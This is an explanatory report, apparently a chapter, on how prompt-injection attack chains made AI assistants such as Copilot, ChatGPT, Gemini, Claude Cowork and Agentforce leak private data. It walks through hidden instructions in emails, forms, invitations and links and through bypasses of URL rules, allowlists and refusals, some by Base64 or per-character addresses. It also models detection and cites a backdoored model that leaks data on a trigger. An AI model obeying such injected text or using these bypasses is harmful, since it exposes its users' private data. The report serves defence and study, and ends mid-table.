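| A permitted service forwards or stores the data | the assistant uploads the prices to the attacker's account at a cloud service the firm also uses | the service, which knows whose account it is |
| The assistant writes where the attacker can read | the assistant adds the prices to a delivery calendar shared with suppliers | whoever manages the calendar's sharing settings and logs |

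Only the first channel is open at Brandt Pumps today, because the assistant can do little more than search mail and show images. The other three rows apply only if the firm gives it more tools. An attack can also combine channels. In EchoLeak, the browser requested an image from a Teams server, which then contacted the attacker.

### Requests from the user's browser

Browser requests are the easiest for a firm to monitor. Ines's computer is on the firm's network, where all staff web traffic passes through a server called a web gateway. The gateway can log or block a request to an unknown site. The chat window's Content Security Policy can stop the request before it leaves her browser. But both safeguards need an accurate list of trusted sites.

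Salesforce's Agentforce platform lets companies build AI agents that work with their customer records. Many of these companies have a web form where potential customers, called leads, can enter their details. The Hacker News (2025) describes how Noma Security put instructions in the form's description field, an attack it named ForcedLeak. When an employee asked Agentforce about the new lead, the agent also looked up data on other leads. It then added an image to its reply, with that data in the image's address. Salesforce's outdated list of trusted domains allowed the image to load from an expired domain that Noma had bought, which sent the data to Noma.

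Salesforce's Content Security Policy should have blocked the image, but Salesforce had let its registration of one permitted domain expire, so anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Noma bought it, and the browser sent the data to Noma's server because the policy still allowed the domain. A gateway that trusted the same domains would also have let the request through.

The lapsed domain registration was probably not the only gap. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a forum repost of Noma's own report, treats it as decisive, but the policy printed there also permitted every address under Amazon's cloud-hosting domain, where anyone can rent a server.

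Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. By then Salesforce had recovered the domain and started blocking its agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. The company presents this as protection for when a prompt injection has already succeeded. Like the old list, the new one needs upkeep, because a domain that expires will stay trusted until someone removes it.

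Some assistants control the browser, so they don't need an image to make it contact the attacker. Willison (2025), in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, summarises a test of the AI browser Fellou by the security team at Brave, which makes a rival browser. When the user asked Fellou to visit a page, instructions on the page made it open the user's Gmail, read the title of the latest email, and visit the attacker's site with that title in the address. A Content Security Policy would not have blocked that visit, because it limits what a page loads, not which site the browser opens next. A company's gateway could still have logged the visit.

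### ShadowLeak and the provider's servers

A firm can't monitor the traffic carrying its stolen data when the assistant's web requests come from the provider's servers. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack of this kind on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and then writes a report. Users can connect Deep Research to their Gmail accounts, so the sources can include their own email.

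The attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find an employee's name and home address in the mailbox, add them to the end of a web address, and open that address. When the user later asks for a report on the day's emails, the agent reads the attacker's email along with the others and follows the instructions. One of OpenAI's servers then requests the page. The attacker's server logs the employee's details, and nothing unusual appears on the user's screen.

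Radware needed several attempts to make this work. The agent refused a plain request to send personal data, and refused again when the email claimed the user had asked for the transfer. The researchers then asked the agent about its tools, read the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, and learned that it had a tool for opening web addresses directly. Naming this tool in the email worked some of the time, and telling the agent to retry after a failure worked more often. But the agent sometimes left the personal data out of the address.

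The attack became reliable when the email included an instruction to convert the data to Base64 first. Base64 is a standard way of writing data with 64 common characters, and anyone can reverse it. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran. It believes the encoding helped because a later check received only a harmless-looking string. As outsiders, its researchers could only infer this from the agent's behavior.

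A web gateway, browser rules, or monitoring software on the user's computer could not have detected the leak, because the request came from OpenAI's servers and never passed through any of them. Radware also points out that ChatGPT loaded images in the browser only from a limited set of domains, while it found no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and sent OpenAI a more reliable version the next day. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware (2025) announced it publicly on 18 September.

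### ZombieAgent and the fixed addresses

To prevent such leaks, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to open web addresses only exactly as it had received them, even when it was instructed to add something. This blocked the method used in ShadowLeak, because an attacker who doesn't know the secret can't write it into an address in advance.

On 26 September 2025, eight days after the ShadowLeak announcement, Radware's Zvika Babo reported a way around the rule. *ZombieAgent* explains that the attacker can include in the email one address for each letter and digit and one for the space. ChatGPT finds the secret, converts it to lower case, and opens the address for each character in turn. To send the word "valve", it opens the addresses for *v*, *a*, *l*, *v* and *e*. ChatGPT hasn't altered any address, but the attacker can read the word from the server's log.

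The attacker also needs to know the order of the characters, and requests don't always arrive in the order they were sent. Babo therefore gave each character a separate address for each position. The *v* at the start of "valve" has a different address from the *v* in fourth place, so the attacker can reassemble the word even if the requests arrive out of order. Covering the 26 letters and 10 digits in ten positions takes 360 addresses.

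OpenAI's rule controlled how ChatGPT could write a web address, but this attack sent information through ChatGPT's choice of address. Converting the data to lower case removes its capitalization. A name or street address is still readable, but a password that mixes capital and small letters is incomplete unless the attacker adds web addresses for the capitals.

Babo also got past two restrictions on ChatGPT's memory, where it stores information between chats. OpenAI did not let ChatGPT use its memory in a chat where it had already used a connector such as Gmail, and did not let it open an attacker's addresses from memory. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use Gmail. If a user shared a poisoned file, the file could make ChatGPT store a rule in memory to read a certain email before every reply. That email contained the attacker's addresses, so ChatGPT leaked data again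 in each new chat.

In another version, the email made ChatGPT send email addresses from the user's inbox to the attacker's server, which then sent the same poisoned email to each address. Radware also leaked data through images in the user's browser, but found that method less reliable and easier to block.

Bugcrowd, which handles reports of security flaws for OpenAI, reproduced the attack on 30 September. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after Babo's first report. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* gives the publication date as 8 January 2026. *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, on the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that OpenAI responded by limiting which links from emails the assistant may open. That restriction is better suited to this attack because it depends on where an address came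 from, and all of the attacker's addresses came from an email.

In September 2025, Anthropic introduced a similar rule for the tool that lets Claude fetch web pages: Claude can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. As Willison wrote, this prevents the common attack in which a model builds an address out of stolen data. But the permitted addresses include those in some tool results, which an attacker may have written, so the rule alone would not stop Claude from choosing among addresses that an attacker had supplied. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains, and developers can also limit the tool to a list of approved domains.

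### How many requests does a secret need?

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A secret with *N* equally likely values holds $\log_2 N$ bits. For a six-digit login code, that is

$$\log_2 10^6\approx 19.9\text{ bits}.$$

An attacker needs 20 yes-or-no signals to leak a six-digit code, since 19 can distinguish only 524,288 codes and 20 can distinguish 1,048,576. If each of ten addresses stands for a digit, one request carries about 3.3 bits and six requests are enough. With more addresses, the attacker needs even fewer requests.

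| Addresses to choose from | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 |

These figures assume that the requests arrive in order. With Babo's method, the attacker would prepare 60 addresses, one for each digit in each of the six positions, and the code would still take six requests. In Zenity's 2024 demonstration against Copilot, the assistant chose between two web pages, the smallest possible set, and leaked one bit.

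Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, express the general idea as a lower limit on the number of answers an attacker needs:

$$T\geq \frac{H(S)}{b}$$

Here $H(S)$ is the entropy of the secret *S*, which measures the attacker's initial uncertainty in bits, and *b* is the most bits one answer can reveal. The total leak is the sum of what each answer adds, so *T* answers can reveal at most $Tb$ bits. In the paper's example, an attacker who can chat with a company's assistant wants a nine-digit project code, which holds about 30 bits. The assistant refuses to state the code, so the attacker asks harmless-looking questions about one digit at a time. The same limit applies when the answers are web requests.

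The paper's experimental figures are much less useful than its formula. They come from simulated attacks on a hypothetical company assistant, and some of the defence figures appear to come from cited work. For example, Balashov and colleagues say that in their own evaluation, marking untrusted text cut attack success from over 50% to under 2%, but they attach a citation to that result. In the text, they also give their detector's success rate as 96% at a 5% false-alarm rate, but their results table lists 75%.

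OpenAI's ban on altering addresses made it much harder to steal a long document. Under ShadowLeak, a single address with 1,000 characters of Base64 could carry 750 characters of ordinary English text. With one request per character, the same text takes 750 requests, which is slow and easy for the provider to notice. The ban did far less to protect a login code, which takes six requests to steal instead of one.

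A cap on the number of requests has the same weakness. If the provider stops the assistant after five requests, an attacker with one address per digit already knows five of the six digits and has only ten codes left to try.

### Permitted services

The attack on Bard showed that an allowlist doesn't stop data from leaving if the attacker can receive it at a permitted address. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes the same weakness in Claude Cowork (a separate product from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork), an agent for everyday office work that Anthropic released as a research preview in January 2026.

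Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the user's own. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that this machine can, by default, contact only domains on a list. The list includes the domain for Anthropic's API, which other programs use to access Claude.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files and uploads a Word document found online, presented as instructions for analysing such files. Hidden text in the document tells Claude to upload the largest file it can find to Anthropic's API and supplies the attacker's API key for the upload. The file therefore ends up in the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it. Cowork does not ask the user to approve any of these steps.

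The allowlist worked as designed, because the file did go to Anthropic. The only sign of theft was the key, which belonged to someone other than the user, so a company that saw only the destination would have had no reason for suspicion. Anthropic could have noticed the mismatch, because it issues the keys and runs the service that received the file.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for this demonstration. The larger Opus 4.5 resists injections better, but it also uploaded customer records in a second test, after a developer gave it a malicious integration guide. PromptArmor gives no success rates for either model.

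Johann Rehberger found the weakness in Anthropic's Claude.ai chat service before Cowork was released. PromptArmor writes that Anthropic acknowledged his report but did not fix the problem. PromptArmor published its own demonstration two days after Cowork's release. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* then reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine to restrict file access.

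PromptArmor found a similar gap in Antigravity, Google's programming tool. According to Willison, the default allowlist for the tool's browser included a public site where anyone can create an address and read every request sent there. Programmers use such sites to test their software, but an attacker could use this one to collect stolen passwords without buying a domain or finding a flaw in the site.

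### Writing where the attacker can read

An assistant can also leak data without contacting any unfamiliar address. In the GitHub case it wrote the secret into a public project, and in the Supabase case into a support ticket, where the attacker could read it. The security firm Miggo found that Google's assistant Gemini could leak details of private meetings through Google Calendar in the same way. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* and The Hacker News reported the flaw in January 2026, after Google had fixed it.

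The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Nothing happened until the victim asked Gemini about their schedule, for example whether they had meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then read the invitation along with the other events and followed its instructions. It summarised the victim's meetings for a given day, including private ones, wrote the summary into the description of a new event, and gave the victim a harmless answer. Whether the attacker could see the new event depended on the company's calendar settings, and Miggo says many configurations allowed it.

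A web gateway would have recorded only ordinary traffic with Google, and a filter for links and images would have found none. The instructions were also hard to recognise as an attack. SecurityWeek quotes Miggo as saying that they could plausibly have come from the user, since people do ask Gemini to summarise their meetings and create events. The calendar service could detect that a new event contained details of private meetings and was visible to an outsider, but only by comparing the event's contents with its sharing settings.

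The security firm Praetorian applies the same reasoning to anything an assistant can write to. The firm got an assistant to write its own Base64-encoded system prompt into a form field. The Hacker News quotes Praetorian's warning that every field, log, database entry or file can become an exit channel, "regardless of how locked down the chat interface is".

Brandt Pumps would therefore need to find out who can read each field before letting its assistant edit order records. A supplier who can see the delivery notes on its own orders could read Ines's rival quotations if the assistant copied them there. Willison discusses a similar risk with a connector that could reply to outsiders' tickets in Atlassian's support software. He recommends that a person confirm any reply an attacker might be able to see.

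## Why do attack chains defeat single checks?

The strongest objection to the idea that chains favour the attacker is that a longer chain should be weaker, because each added stage gives the defender another chance to stop the attack. The attacker at Brandt Pumps needed all four stages to steal Ines's three prices, so the firm could have prevented the theft by stopping any one of them. This objection is older than AI assistants.

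In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin divided spies' attacks on company networks into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization (building the malicious file), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. They called this sequence a "kill chain", a term from military targeting. An intruder has to complete all seven phases, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". They concluded that such intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders.

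Three attempts by one group over seven months illustrate this. In December, the defenders block the delivery and discover an exploit that nobody had a defence against. In March, the group reuses the exploit but delivers it differently, which gets it past the earlier delivery checks. By June, the defenders have safeguards at every phase from weaponization to command and control. All three attempts fail because at least one safeguard is in place each time.

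The defenders win here because they learn from each attempt faster than the intruders change their methods. This is harder with an AI assistant because an attacker can retry with almost no effort, replace a blocked stage with a different one, and steal data through a series of actions that each look legitimate.

### Twenty attempts

Suppose an attacker's email gets past the input filter with a probability of 0.3, takes over the model with a probability of 0.9, and gets data out with a probability of 0.8. All three figures are invented. The chance that one email succeeds is

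$$0.3\times 0.9\times 0.8=0.216,$$

or about one in five, which is lower than the chance at any single stage. So far Hutchins and colleagues are right. But the attacker can send more emails, to other employees or in other words. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is $1-(1-0.216)^n$. That is 52% for three attempts, 91% for ten and 99% for twenty.

The firm now adds a second check. How much it helps depends on which attacks it stops.

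| Second check | Chance per attempt | Chance over 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.216 | 99% |
| Stops 90% of attacks, independently of the filter | 0.022 | 35% |
| Stops 90% of attacks, including all those the filter stops | 0.072 | 78% |
| Stops only attacks that the filter also stops | 0.216 | 99% |

With an independent check, the attacker would need more than 200 attempts to get back to 99%. The check in the third row performs just as well when tested alone, but most of what it stops would never have reached the model anyway. The check in the last row adds nothing, even if it tests well.

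The model also assumes that the probabilities stay the same and that attempts are independent. If a filter always gives the same email the same score, sending it twenty times is no better than sending it once. The 0.3 might also reflect differences between firms, with the filter never stopping this attacker at 30% of firms and always stopping them at the rest. Twenty attempts against one firm would then have only about a 30% chance of producing at least one success. However, an attacker who adjusts each email based on the last failure should do better than the model predicts.

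### Checks that share a blind spot

Two input filters trained on the same public attacks are likely to miss the same new ones. Brodt and colleagues warn of a similar problem in systems where several AI agents must agree before an action goes ahead. Requiring agreement makes a successful attack less likely, but the agents can all be wrong for the same reason.

Checks at different stages can also fail together if they rely on the same model for information. In EchoLeak, the list of sources might have alerted the employee, but the attacker had told the model, in an email, what to leave out. Asking the user to approve an action has the same weakness if everything the user knows about the action comes from the assistant under attack. The Hacker News describes an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which the attacker forges a confirmation prompt and the user, trusting it, approves malicious code.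 The attack affects Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat for programmers.

### Who learns from a failed attempt?

Hutchins and colleagues treat every repeated attempt as a liability for the intruder, because it shows the defenders something they can use. The probability model leaves this out, but it is easy to add. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that the defender notices a failed attempt and shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker with unlimited attempts then succeeds with probability

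$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,d}.$$

With *s* at 0.216, a defender who notices half of the failed attempts limits the attacker's overall chance of success to 36%, about as low as the independent check did over twenty attempts. If the defender notices only one failure in twenty, that chance rises to 85%. In theory, then, paying attention to failed attacks is as valuable as adding another good filter.

Many failed attacks leave the firm nothing to notice. If the assistant's search never retrieves the attacker's email, it sits in the mailbox like any other message. An attacker can also buy the same assistant and test on that, out of the firm's sight, much as Khan tested his attack on Cline on a copy of the project. Attackers are also hard to block when they need only a new email address to try again. Hutchins and colleagues could count on spies reusing their tools and servers, because building new ones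 for every intrusion was too expensive. Defenders of AI assistants can't count on the same reuse, because rewording a paragraph takes almost no effort.

### Reprompt and the second request

Microsoft's consumer assistant, Copilot Personal, had a safeguard against sending private data to outside sites, but it covered only the first request. The security firm Varonis describes this gap in *Reprompt* (2026).

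The attack began with a link to Microsoft's own site. The link's address contained a prompt, which Copilot carried out as if the user had typed it. The prompt told Copilot to open a page on the attacker's server and include private data in the page's address. In a test with a dummy phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first request. But the prompt also told Copilot to make every call twice and compare the results, and the second request included the phrase. Varonis suspects that Microsoft checked only the first request for speed.

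This retry differs from the twenty emails, since the attacker didn't need luck. The second request met no check at all.

The server's reply contained the next instruction. Copilot sent the user's local time, then their location, then whatever else it knew about them, and finally a summary of their last conversation. The exchange continued even after the user closed the Copilot tab. Someone inspecting the original link could not have told what the attacker would steal, because those instructions arrived later.

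According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. The flaw did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### SearchLeak and the late clean-up

In June 2026 Varonis published *SearchLeak*, a similar chain against Enterprise Search in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. It also began with a link to a Microsoft site, and Copilot again treated the search query in the address as instructions. Varonis was surprised that this worked in the business product, which is supposed to have extra safeguards.

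The instructions made Copilot find an email and put its subject line in the address of an image. To guard against dangerous output, Microsoft's software wrapped each finished reply in a code block, which makes a browser show an image's code as text instead of loading the image. However, the reply appeared on the screen while Copilot was still writing it, so the browser loaded the image and sent out the subject line before the software added the code block.

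Copilot's Content Security Policy would still have blocked an image from the attacker's server, but it allowed images from Bing. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches a picture from any address it receives, so it passed the request on to the attacker's server, as Teams had in EchoLeak. The attack exposed only an email's subject line, but many services put login codes there.

Varonis writes that every link in this chain was necessary. This is in effect the kill-chain argument, because fixing any one of the three weaknesses would have stopped the attack. Microsoft had safeguards against the last two steps, but they were bound to fail because the clean-up always came after the browser had loaded the image, and Bing always fetched whatever was requested.

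The probability model suits stages where a language model or classifier makes a judgement, but it describes ordinary software flaws poorly. A flawed safeguard can stop every attack its designers thought of and still fail whenever an attack uses the flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw only once, usually without the defender noticing, and can then use it on every victim until someone repairs it.

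### How severe was SearchLeak?

Published severity ratings for the flaw differ. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-42824, rates it critical on the company's own scale but 6.5 out of 10, or medium, on the industry's standard scale. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or high, because it judged that the attack needed no user interaction. The Next Web, however, says that both records show 6.5.

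A tracking site's copy of the scoring history, also titled *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), supports Expert Insights' account. It lists Microsoft's rating from 4 June and a second rating from 8 June, which differs only in assuming no user interaction. Microsoft's rating assumes that the user must act, which fits the demonstrated attack better because the victim had to click a link.

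Microsoft also scored similar chains differently. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both used Copilot to take data from a mailbox, but Microsoft rated EchoLeak's scope as "changed", meaning that a flaw in one component exposed another, and SearchLeak's as "unchanged". With a changed scope, Microsoft's score for SearchLeak would have been 7.4.

The description in Microsoft's record is a bigger problem than the score for a firm worried about the next attack chain. Microsoft describes SearchLeak there as a single command injection and mentions neither the late clean-up nor Bing. Microsoft and Varonis both report that the flaw is fixed, but neither says which of the three weaknesses Microsoft closed. Closing any one of them would stop SearchLeak but leave the other two available for another attack.

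### CoSnitch and the helpful refusals

Microsoft fixed a third chain on 18 August 2026. *CoSnitch* (Varonis, 2026) describes how a link to Copilot Personal could again run the attacker's prompt. This time, a prompt in the address only filled in the text box, so the user still had to press Enter, but a second, undocumented setting in the address removed that step.

The researchers learned about the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run by itself. Each time, Copilot explained the technical reasons, and they based their next question on its explanation. Eventually Copilot named the setting and described the protections that had supposedly disabled it. The researchers tried the setting and it worked. They had learned from every refusal, whereas Hutchins and colleagues expected defenders to be the ones who learn from failed attempts.

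The prompt could then make Copilot use any service the victim had connected to it. In one test, Copilot retrieved a Gmail message that contained a password in plain text. Copilot could then leak the data much as in ShadowLeak, by including it in a web address that it opened with its function for summarising web pages. To anyone watching the network, this would look like Copilot fetching a web page as usual.

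Varonis also found that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page with hidden instructions, Copilot could store those instructions in its memory. They then affected later conversations until the user deleted them, even if the user changed their password. Varonis presents all this as one chain, but the theft from Gmail did not need the memory flaw.

Varonis writes about data leaving enterprises, but Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* lists as affected only the consumer edition, which is used with personal accounts. Varonis knows of no criminal use of the flaw.

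### Replacing the broken part

| Chain | Product | What started it | Safeguard that failed | What contacted the attacker's server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | an email that Copilot retrieved | link removal missed a second notation | a Teams server |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | a link | the data check covered only the first request | Copilot |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | a link | the clean-up came after the image had loaded | a Bing server |
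| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | a link | a hidden setting bypassed the Enter key | Copilot |

The flaws in this table are not simply one bug that one company failed to fix. The Next Web, writing before CoSnitch became public, overstated the pattern when it counted three disclosures in six months, each of which got past the protections added after the one before. EchoLeak and SearchLeak became public a year apart, and Reprompt, which came between them, affected a different product. CoSnitch does not prove that Microsoft's repair of Reprompt failed either, because Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, a month before that repair, although it remained open for about seven months afterwards.

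EchoLeak and SearchLeak are the fairest attacks to compare because both affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each needed a way to control Copilot's reply, a gap in how that reply was sanitized, and a permitted Microsoft server that would forward a request. After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, SearchLeak used a different flaw for each of the three.

The last stage of the attack is hard to close because an attacker may be able to replace a blocked route with another. Copilot's list of permitted image servers had about 30 entries when Aim examined it. Suppose each entry has an independent 5% chance of including a function that fetches outside addresses. The chance that at least one does is $1-0.95^{30}$, or 79%. If Microsoft finds one such function and removes it, the chance that another exists among the remaining 29 entries is still 77%.

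Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* presents another chain against Copilot, since repaired, that used an HTML preview instead of an image to send data out. The kill-chain argument holds for a particular chain with particular parts. To use it against the next chain, a defender has to close every route through a stage, including those nobody has found yet.

### Counting stages in 36 published attacks

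An attack can skip some stages. Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 published incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, using their own seven-stage kill chain. They counted a stage only if the attack included it, and their main table gives the following totals.

| Stage | Attacks that included it |
|---|---|
| Initial access (the injection) | 36 |
| Jailbreaking | 33 |
| Reconnaissance by the injected prompt | 1 |
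| Persistence | 17 |
| Command and control | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 11 |
| Action on the objective | 36 |

None of the 36 attacks used all seven stages, and Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may skip or merge stages. Hutchins and colleagues reason that defenders can stop an intruder at any phase because the intruder must pass through all of them. But a safeguard against persistence would have had nothing to stop in 19 of the 36 attacks.

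The paper gives conflicting totals for attacks with four or more stages. Its abstract counts at least 21 and its introduction at least 15, but its table shows 22, of which 13 had four stages and nine had five. The 15 are the attacks from 2025 and January 2026. The 21 may come from a passage that reports two five-stage attacks in 2024, where the table lists three.

Brodt and colleagues see a steady increase in the number of stages per attack. None of the three attacks from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. Most of the rise happened between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 figure is based on only three attacks. The longest attacks have had five stages since March 2024, when researchers demonstrated Morris II, a self-copying prompt that spread between email assistants.

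These figures can't show how often chains succeed, because researchers publish the attacks that worked, especially the striking ones, and nobody collects the chains that failed at the second stage. The number of stages counted also depends on the definitions. EchoLeak counts as having a persistence stage because its email waited in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, but the theft from Claude Cowork doesn't, because the user uploaded the document. Either fact is weak evidence of how many safeguards the attacker had to overcome. The study does establish that chains of four or five stages have worked against products that people use.

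### Harmless one at a time

A single check can also inspect every action correctly and still miss the attack. *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of simulated agent runs for testing detectors, includes a short banking example in which the agent looks up a customer's credit score, an account balance and the fees for a loan. The fee result contains injected text, and in the next step the agent adds a new payee.

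Adding payees is part of a banking agent's job. Every run in the collection uses only tools from the agent's field of work, so a check on whether the agent is allowed to use a tool would never raise an alarm. The fourth step is suspicious only because of the third step and because the customer had not asked for a payee.

*AgentDrift* labels each step as harmless or as serving the attacker, so its users can test whether a detector finds the point where a run goes wrong. It includes attacked runs, 4,000 ordinary ones, and runs in which the agent reads the injected text, explains why it won't comply and finishes the original task. An input filter should flag this last kind because the attack text is present, but a monitor that checks actions should let them continue. Another group of harmless runs shares some surface features with attacks, so a detector that relies only on those features would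 flag them too.

Brandt Pumps would face the same difficulty. Suppose its staff use the assistant in 10,000 sessions a month. The assistant reads text from outside the firm in 2,000 of them, searches mail in 3,000 and loads an outside image in 1,000. An alarm on any one of these actions would go off at least 1,000 times a month. If the three are unrelated, only about 60 sessions would contain all of them. Very few of those would load an image whose address contains text from the mail search, which is the one feature that makes Ines's session a theft.

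### What a monitor of the whole sequence can detect

To find that feature, a monitor has to track what moved between the steps, not just which steps took place. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) makes this point about assistants connected through the Model Context Protocol. Attacks there mostly change what the tool calls contain and leave the structural record of the calls looking normal, so a detector that uses only that record is ineffective.

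The paper's own detector turns each session into a graph. Each tool call is a point, and lines between points show the order of the calls and where data from one call went into another. In a graph of Ines's session, one line would run from the PDF to the mail search and another from the search results to the image's address. The paper also argues for testing such detectors on tasks they weren't trained on. Otherwise a detector could pass by memorizing the tasks, much as some input filters did well only on attacks like those in their training data.

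A sequence monitor could also help when there is no poisoned document, because it checks what the assistant does. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a model tampered with during fine-tuning. When a trigger appears, the model reads the user's details from session memory and sends them out inside requests that look like normal retrieval. An input filter has no injected document to catch, but a sequence monitor could still track the details from the memory call to the outgoing request.

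Attackers can make that connection harder to see. Base64 changes the text, so a monitor that searches for an exact copy will miss it unless it decodes the address first. ZombieAgent leaked data through the choice of which addresses ChatGPT opened, so the addresses themselves contained none of it. To catch this, a monitor would have to detect that ChatGPT was opening a long series of nearly identical addresses after reading private mail. Attackers can also spread the steps over time. Brodt and colleagues describe injected text that tells the model to wait until the user says "thanks" before acting. The harmful call then follows a new message from the user, and a monitor that starts afresh with each message would find nothing wrong with it. When the instructions are stored in memory, the gap can be weeks.

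Some defenders also cannot see the whole sequence. In SearchLeak, Copilot's log would have shown a mail search and a reply. Microsoft could in principle have matched that log with Bing's records, but its customer could have seen only a visit to Bing.

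## How often do such attacks succeed in tests and in the wild?

The success rates given so far for Brandt Pumps are fictional. Researchers have measured real ones, but the published figures cover three different things: how often a model follows an injected instruction, how often a full attack chain delivers data to the attacker, and how often an attack harms a real victim.

How often a model obeys injected instructions is a poor guide to how often attacks leak data or lead to a break-in. Suppose a test finds that a model obeys 5% of injected instructions, and an attacker sends 1,000 poisoned emails to firms that use it. Their assistants retrieve 200 of the emails, and the model obeys ten. In four of those ten cases, the assistant has private data and a way to send it out, so the attacker receives four sets of data. Only one contains anything useful, a working password that the attacker uses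 to break in. The model obeyed 5% of the instructions it read, but 0.4% of the emails leaked data and 0.1% led to a break-in. A benchmark can also understate the risk, because an attacker who tests many wordings and sends only the best one should do better than the benchmark's average attack.

### Data theft through web search

Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, measured the second rate. They built an agent that could fetch web pages and search a fictional company's knowledge base, which held a secret about a project. A user asked the agent to summarize a blog post that contained instructions, in white text, to look up the secret, add it to a web address and open that address. An attack counted as a success only if the agent delivered the secret.

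The researchers used 89 attack templates, each in its original form and 11 altered ones, such as a Hindi translation or Base64. That made 1,068 attacks on each of 28 models. xAI's Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of them, and the next highest rate was Mercury's, at 29.1%. Fifteen models leaked it less than 2% of the time, including six at 0.0%, among them Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano. Larger models were not consistently safer.

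These averages probably understate the danger from a careful attacker. Most of the alterations made the attacks less effective, and an attacker doesn't have to use them. In their original form, the best templates worked on almost a third of the models. Rall and colleagues also tried each attack only once.

Other choices favoured the attacker. The researchers sent the agent straight to the malicious page, which removed the delivery stage, and added no safeguards around the model. The zeros are also hard to interpret. Rall and colleagues credit the low rates for OpenAI's models to training in the instruction hierarchy, but a small model can also avoid leaking data because it fails to carry out several steps in the right order.

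### A birthday in a server log

Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, measured the first rate and demonstrated the second without measuring it. In their scenario, a user asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page that the attacker controls. The page begins with ordinary text. A hidden passage then presents everything so far, including the user's request, as a worked example, and follows it with the attacker's task. This technique, which the researchers call "exemplification", exploits a model's tendency to continue a pattern.

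The technique worked against ChatGPT 5.3 in 121 of 168 attempts (72%). An older technique, in which the attacker pretends that the user's task is already complete, worked in 4 of 136 (3%). A firm that tested the model only with the older technique would therefore have found it fairly safe and missed its vulnerability to the newer one.

The researchers tested the full chain on ChatGPT 5.2 with a fictitious birthday, which they assumed the chatbot had in its memory. Chatbots often refuse to put personal data in a web address, so the hidden text sent ChatGPT to a second page with jailbreak instructions. ChatGPT then opened an address containing the birthday. The attacker's server logged all three requests within five seconds.

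The paper gives no success rate for the whole theft, and the 72% doesn't account for how often the jailbreak works. If the jailbreak worked one time in ten, for example, the whole attack would work about 7% of the time. The researchers also wrote all the prompts in Korean, assumed that the attacker could predict the user's request, and found that small changes in tone affected the results.

The log dates from 3 February 2026, when OpenAI already had its rule against adding data to web addresses. That rule should have blocked the last request. Yang, Na and Choi do not mention the rule, so it is unclear whether it failed or did not cover this kind of browsing.

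### One attempt or many

Developers publish how often prompt injections succeed in system cards, documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the main prompt injection results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. They come from a benchmark that Anthropic developed with the security firm Gray Swan and two government institutes, one British and one American. According to the Japanese news aggregator TechFeed, the benchmark covers 28 scenarios in programming, tool use and on-screen computer use, with 1,130 attacks that work in many settings.

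For earlier models, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from an older Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat reports Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
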